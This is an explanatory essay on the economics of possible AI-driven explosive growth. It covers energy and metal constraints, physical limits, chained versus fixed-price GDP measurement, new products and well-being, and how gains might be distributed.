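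### Replacing energy takes time

In *Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity* (2021), John Hassler, Per Krusell and Conny Olovsson found that the elasticity of substitution (σ) between energy and the combination of capital and labour is close to zero from one year to the next in US data. For example, a factory with a gas furnace needs about as much gas after the price doubles as before. At a σ of 0.02, doubling the relative price of energy would reduce energy use per unit of other inputs by only 1.4%.

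Over decades, high resource prices lead companies to invent ways of using less. Hassler and his co-authors find that energy-saving technology began improving much faster when the oil shocks of the 1970s hit. In their model, shifting research toward saving energy makes energy fairly easy to replace in the long run, even if its price keeps rising, but leaves less research for making labour and capital more productive.

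The 2026 crisis in the Strait of Hormuz may become another test of how energy shocks affect energy-saving inventions, though it is too early to see the effect. Evans (2026), writing for Carbon Brief about the latest *World Energy Outlook*, reports that the International Energy Agency (IEA) calls the crisis the largest energy shock in history. The IEA's director says the crisis is speeding up the move to electricity, but the agency's main long-term scenarios changed little from the year before.

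Given these findings, energy is a more serious obstacle to fast growth than to a large economy. Over a century, an economy can redesign its machines and products to need less energy, but one that doubles every two or three years has to build most of its equipment with the technology it already has. If σ is near zero, output can grow only as fast as the energy supply plus the yearly gain in efficiency. The energy supply grew 1.7% in 2025. With efficiency improving at its average pace of 1.1%, that would allow growth of 2.8%, close to the world economy's normal rate. To grow 30% a year, the economy would have to expand its energy supply by almost 30% a year, or automated research would have to improve efficiency many times faster.

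### Metals and recycling

Unlike fuels, metals are not destroyed by use. Trammell and Korinek point out that even the "rare-earth" metals in electronics occur in low concentrations throughout the Earth's crust. With enough energy to mine and refine them, they should not limit growth permanently. Copper makes up roughly 55 parts per million of the crust, so the top kilometre of the world's land contains enough for about a million years of mining at the present rate, or ten thousand years at a hundred times that rate. But ordinary rock has about a hundredth as much copper as today's ores, so producing a tonne from it would mean crushing a hundred times as much rock. The supply of metal is therefore limited largely by energy and by where people will accept mines.

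Recycling can support a large economy, but it can't supply most of the metal for a fast-growing one. If recyclers recover 90% of a metal each time it is scrapped, each tonne mined eventually supplies ten tonnes for manufacturing, and at 99% it supplies a hundred. But while the economy grows, the scrap comes from products made when the economy was smaller. If products last ten years and metal use grows 3% a year, perfect recycling could supply 74% of the metal that industry needs. At 30% growth it could supply only 7%, and mining would have to provide the rest.

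### How long could growth last?

Some writers have used the number of atoms in our galaxy, about 10⁷⁰, to show that today's growth cannot continue for very long by historical standards. In a 2009 blog post, Robin Hanson calculated that an economy that doubles every 15 years would be about 10²⁰⁰ times larger after ten thousand years. Holden Karnofsky made a similar calculation in his essay *This Can't Go On* (2021), using a growth rate of 2% a year. After 8,200 years, the economy would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times as large as today's, so each atom in the galaxy would have to support more than one economy the size of the present world's.

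The exact date is uncertain because people can create more value by rearranging the same atoms, but it is hard to imagine packing a whole world economy's worth of value into every atom. The speed of light would limit energy use sooner. If a civilisation that has spread to other stars increases its energy use by 3% a year, the volume of space it uses must also grow 3% a year, so the radius of that volume grows 1% a year. Once the radius reaches 100 light years, the frontier is moving at the speed of light, and growth has to slow. Starting from today's energy use, that would happen in about 1,300 years. Faster growth would bring the frontier to the speed of light at a smaller radius and an earlier date.

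These arguments make a convincing case against thousands of years of exponential growth, but the economy could still grow enormously before reaching the limits they describe. A hundredfold increase is only two factors of ten, and a thousandfold increase three, compared with about seventy in Karnofsky's limit. The heat that the Earth can release is a much tighter limit, but it still allows a hundredfold increase in energy use with serious but survivable damage to the climate, and more if most of the energy is solar.

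## What would it mean for output to be a hundred times larger?

An economy a hundred times larger than today's would increase its output of some goods far more than others. It might make ten thousand times as many computer chips, ten times as many houses and no more paintings by Rembrandt. Whether these changes add up to a hundredfold increase in total output depends on how much weight each product gets.

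### Fixed and chained prices

Real GDP uses prices to add up different products, so statisticians must choose which year's prices to use. BEA's *Estimating Methods* (2023), a chapter of the US Bureau of Economic Analysis handbook, gives an example. In the first year, people buy 10 apples at 20 cents and 30 oranges at 10 cents. In the second, they buy 20 apples at 25 cents and 20 oranges at 20 cents. At the first year's prices, output rises from $5 to $6, or 20%. At the second year's prices, it rises from $8.50 to $9, or 6%. The Bureau takes the geometric mean of the two growth factors (a Fisher index), which gives growth of 12.7%.

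The choice of prices matters much more over longer periods. The quantities of products that get cheaper tend to grow most, and old prices give these products too much weight. In *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data*, Whelan (2000) calculated US growth in 1998 using the prices of different years. Growth was 4.5% at 1995 prices, 6.5% at 1990 prices, 18.8% at 1980 prices and 37.4% at 1970 prices, the last of which would count as explosive growth.

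To avoid this problem, the Bureau switched to chained indexes in 1996. It now compares each year only with the year before, using the prices of those two years, and multiplies the yearly changes together. Growth is then very nearly

g = s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + … + sₙgₙ

where gᵢ is the growth of product i and sᵢ is its share of spending. In an example from the San Francisco Fed's *Using Chain-Weighted NIPA Data* (2002), the output of computers grows 10% a year and that of oranges stays constant. If people always spend half their money on each, chained growth is 5% every year. At the first year's prices, growth would start at 5% and approach 10% as computers came to dominate the total.

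A drawback of chaining is that the real output of the parts no longer adds up to the total. Subtracting real computer output from real GDP would imply growth of only 2.1% a year in the rest of the US economy from 1996 to 1998, when GDP grew 3.8% a year. Whelan shows that this calculation greatly understates growth outside computing. For the same reason, the share of a future economy devoted to AI will have to be calculated from spending at current prices, not from real quantities.

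### A thousand times more goods and no more services

Suppose people spend half their money on machine-made goods and half on human services. Over several decades, the output of goods rises a thousandfold while the output of services does not change. The table shows total output as a multiple of its original level, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between goods and services.

| | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
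|---|---|---|---|
| At the first year's prices | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| At the last year's prices | 1.0 | 2.0 | 32 |
| Fisher index, first year against last | 22 | 32 | 126 |
| Chained index | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |
| Goods' final share of spending | 0.1% | 50% | 97% |

The economy makes the same things in every cell, yet measured output ranges from unchanged to 500 times larger. At σ = 0.5, goods become so cheap that people spend almost all their money on services, and chained output only doubles. If goods grow 30% a year at this σ, chained growth starts at about 15%, falls to 2% after ten years and is below 0.2% after twenty. A hundredfold rise in chained output would require 361 times as many goods at σ = 2 and 10,000 times as many at σ = 1, and would be impossible at σ = 0.5 with any quantity of goods.

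The chained row agrees with the formulas used for partial automation, which also hold σ constant. According to Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, chained output tracks people's well-being reliably only if everyone has the same tastes and richer people divide their spending in the same proportions as poorer people. Neither condition holds in practice. A hundredfold gain in a task model therefore means a hundredfold rise in chained GDP under these assumptions, while a hundredfold rise in energy use or factory output may correspond to a much smaller rise in GDP.

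The two Fisher results at σ = 0.5 differ elevenfold only because one compares the first and last years directly and the other compares each year with the next. Erdil and Besiroglu anticipate this problem by defining explosive growth in terms of output as statistical agencies measure it, with new products included and measurements taken often enough. If prices changed as much in one year as they now do in decades, yearly measurements would be too infrequent.

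Valuing future output at first-year prices can make a trivial change look enormous, even though it may seem the natural way to judge the future from today's point of view. Trammell imagines someone turning the oceans into orange juice. At today's prices this would count as an economic explosion, although people would gain only free juice.

### What happened with computers

Computing has already grown by far more than a hundredfold, with a 100-million-fold rise in transistors since the 1970s, yet its share of the economy has stayed small. In slides from May 2026, Jones charts that share at roughly 3% to 4.5% of value added from 1985 to 2025.

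Under the formula for chained growth, a 100-million-fold increase in transistors with a constant share of 3.5% multiplies output by only (10⁸)^0.035, or about 1.9. With fixed prices and the same initial share, it would multiply output by 3.5 million. Even 1.9 is probably too high, because transistor counts overstate the growth in useful computing. But the calculation leaves out discoveries and products that computers made possible.

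Forecasts that count chips, AI workers or model-generated text are therefore a poor guide to GDP by themselves. These quantities could grow a thousandfold and add only modestly to output if their share of spending stayed small. AI would have a much larger effect if it took over enough new work for its share of spending to rise even as its price fell.

### More of the same, or something new?

In a talk on *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, Trammell describes an imaginary society whose only product is horses. As its people get more horses, their well-being rises towards a ceiling. A middle-class person today seems better off than a member of that society could be with any number of horses. If so, no number of horses is equivalent to a modern middle-class income, and the question of how many times richer we are than that society has no answer.

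William Nordhaus suggested valuing a new product by the extra income that would make up for not having it. Trammell objects that for some products no amount of income would be enough. In many growth models, new products are substitutes for old ones, so a large enough quantity of old products could always replace them. In Trammell's model they are complements, and each new product raises the limit on how well off income can make people.

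Suppose consuming c units of a product gives a person c/(1 + c) units of well-being. One unit gives 0.5, and a hundred units of the same product give 0.99, which is less than twice as much. One unit each of a hundred different products gives 50. A hundredfold increase in output could therefore improve people's lives a little or a lot, depending on how much of it consists of new products.

New products can also lower measured growth. In one of Trammell's examples, the supply of food grows 5% a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, and the supply of performances grows only 1% a year. As food becomes more abundant, people spend a growing share of their money on music, and GDP growth falls from 5% towards 1%. Suppose, for simplicity, that growth stays at 5% for fifty years and then drops to 1%. After a century, GDP is 19 times its original level, compared with 131 times if nobody had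 invented quartets. The economy with quartets has the lower GDP, even though its people have just as much food and also have music.

This resembles Baumol's cost disease, but it can happen even if machines do all the work. It requires new products to grow more slowly than old ones, and Trammell accepts that some, such as semiconductors, have grown much faster. He gives two reasons to expect slow growth anyway. A wider range of products spreads researchers more thinly, and producers have little experience with a new product while they make little of it. Both reasons are plausible, but robots that could redesign factories quickly might weaken the second reason.

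The steady growth of the past might come from new products. In another of Trammell's models, every product eventually becomes free and unlimited, but by then people spend their money on newer ones that are still scarce, so measured growth never changes. *Non-Exponential Growth Theory* (Horii, 2023) also obtains steady GDP growth from a constant number of new products a year, without an exponential rise in quantity, quality or variety. Jones and Tonetti left new products out of their main model. They explored a version that included them but found it much more complicated, with many of the same predictions.

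To find out how much new products have improved people's lives, Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, use the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from the extra pay that people accept for dangerous jobs. People give up more money to avoid a risk of death if their remaining life is worth more to them, or if an extra dollar is worth less. Interest rates indicate how fast the value of an extra dollar changes. This gives

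growth of lifetime well-being = growth of the value of life + impatience − interest rate

The US figures for 1940 to 2024 are 6.0% + 1% − 4.7% = 2.3% a year. Lifetime well-being rises more than fivefold, while a standard calculation based on consumption shows it roughly doubling. Trammell and Jones suggest that new and better products raised the ceiling.

The result is sensitive to how the calculation is done. With an interest rate four percentage points above that on short-term government debt, it implies that well-being has fallen by more than half. One version in Trammell and Jones's slides shows a decline of 0.5% a year since 1980, even though that period brought the internet and many new medicines. The method is a promising way to include new products, but it does not yet reliably measure their value.

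### Could people want that much?

World output is roughly $15,000 per person a year, so a hundredfold rise would bring it to $1.5 million. The richest people already spend more than that, which counts against the claim that nobody could use so much. A thousandfold rise, to $15 million per person, would exceed what all but a few people have ever spent in a year.

But the spending of the rich is an imperfect guide to a world where everyone is rich. They buy other people's time, homes in the best places and things that show their rank. Robots might provide everyone with a cook and a driver, but they cannot give everyone the best view in the city or a place in the top 1%. The rich can also buy only what already exists. Nathan Rothschild, one of the richest men of his time, died of an infection in 1836, about a century before antibiotics.

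If the quantity of every product rose a hundredfold, chained GDP would rise a hundredfold too, even if people hardly cared about the increase. Satiation could still limit GDP growth indirectly, because people might work and invest less, or spend their money on things whose supply grows slowly. New products weaken the first effect. In an abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods* (2023), Trammell argues that people have more reason to save if they expect future money to buy things that do not yet exist.

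Goods in fixed supply could hold down measured growth permanently. Suppose people initially spend 5% of their money on historic art, private beaches and similar goods, everything else grows a thousandfold, and the elasticity of substitution (σ) between the two groups is 0.5. Chained GDP then rises only about 20-fold. If the government had banned the sale of the fixed goods at the start, GDP would have risen a thousandfold, although people would have been worse off. Unlike an energy shortage, a fixed supply of these goods does not stop the economy from producing more of everything else.

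Trammell gives about a one in three chance that some good in fixed supply, possibly a natural resource, permanently holds back GDP before its growth rate rises more than tenfold. Overall, he thinks the growth rate is about equally likely to peak below or above ten times its present level. If machines do everything, he would not be surprised by a peak a trillion times today's rate. These are judgements, not results of a model, and their wide range shows how little growth theory constrains GDP so far outside experience.

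### Total output and the typical person

Total output can rise because there are more people, because each person produces more, or because machines produce more machines. For most of history, it rose mainly because the population grew, so the world economy expanded enormously while most people stayed poor. The next table starts with a hundredfold rise in total output and shows how much of it might reach a typical person. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

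| Measure and added assumption | Multiple of today's level |
|---|---|
| Total output | 100 |
| Output per person, if the population grows by half | 67 |
| Consumption per person, if investment rises from 25% to 60% of output | 36 |
| Consumption per person among the less wealthy 99%, if their share of consumption falls from 80% to 20% | 9 |

A ninefold gain would still be enormous, but far smaller than a hundredfold one. If the owners of machines received nearly all the new income and reinvested it, most people might gain nothing.

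GDP counts a new machine in the year someone builds it, even if it never makes anything people want. The usual justification is that the economy could have made consumer goods instead. That is reasonable if factories can switch easily, but not if most of them make chips and mining equipment. GDP also counts machines that replace worn-out ones. If an economy has $2 of machinery for each dollar of yearly output and a fifth of it wears out each year, replacements alone take up 40% of GDP. By contrast, the electricity an AI system uses is an input, like a factory's, so it adds to GDP only through the value of what the system produces.

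The AI boom already consists largely of investment. Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* summarises a paper that puts the capital spending of the five largest cloud computing companies at about $380 billion in 2025, $755 billion in 2026 and $1.09 trillion in 2027. Building data centres raises GDP now, but people benefit only if the services they run prove useful. GDP excludes imports, so spending on foreign chips adds nothing to US output when the chips arrive.

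### What GDP could miss

GDP gives no weight to products that nobody pays for, so it can miss much of what people gain from free apps and websites. The gap could grow if AI made expensive services free. Suppose people replace half of their visits to the doctor with free advice from an AI system. Real output does not fall if statisticians treat the advice as the same service at a lower price, but if they leave it out because it is free, the measured output of doctors' visits halves even if patients get better care. The GDP-B project tries to fill this gap by asking people how much money they would accept to give up a free product.

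Changes in quality are hard to measure too. If a product gets better and more expensive, and statisticians miss the improvement, they count the higher price as inflation and understate growth. They adjust for some improvements, for example by estimating what buyers pay for a computer's speed and memory. Whelan notes that this method revealed enormous falls in the price of computing power, but BEA acknowledges that no method is perfect in every case.

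GDP can also overstate progress. When a family starts eating in restaurants instead of cooking at home, GDP rises by the value of the cooking and serving, even if the family eats no better. Household robots could reverse this by bringing cooking, cleaning and care back into the home, where GDP does not count them. Pollution and the loss of natural beauty do not directly reduce GDP, so it could overstate how much an industrial boom improved people's lives.

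Even an error of several percentage points a year would hardly hide growth of 30%, but the shift of spending towards scarce things could hide it almost completely. Trammell therefore suggests using energy use to measure the physical scale of the economy, and an improved version of the value-of-life method to measure how well people live. He thinks GDP growth may still be a fair guide to how fast the world seems to change, because people may focus most on the things they spend most on.
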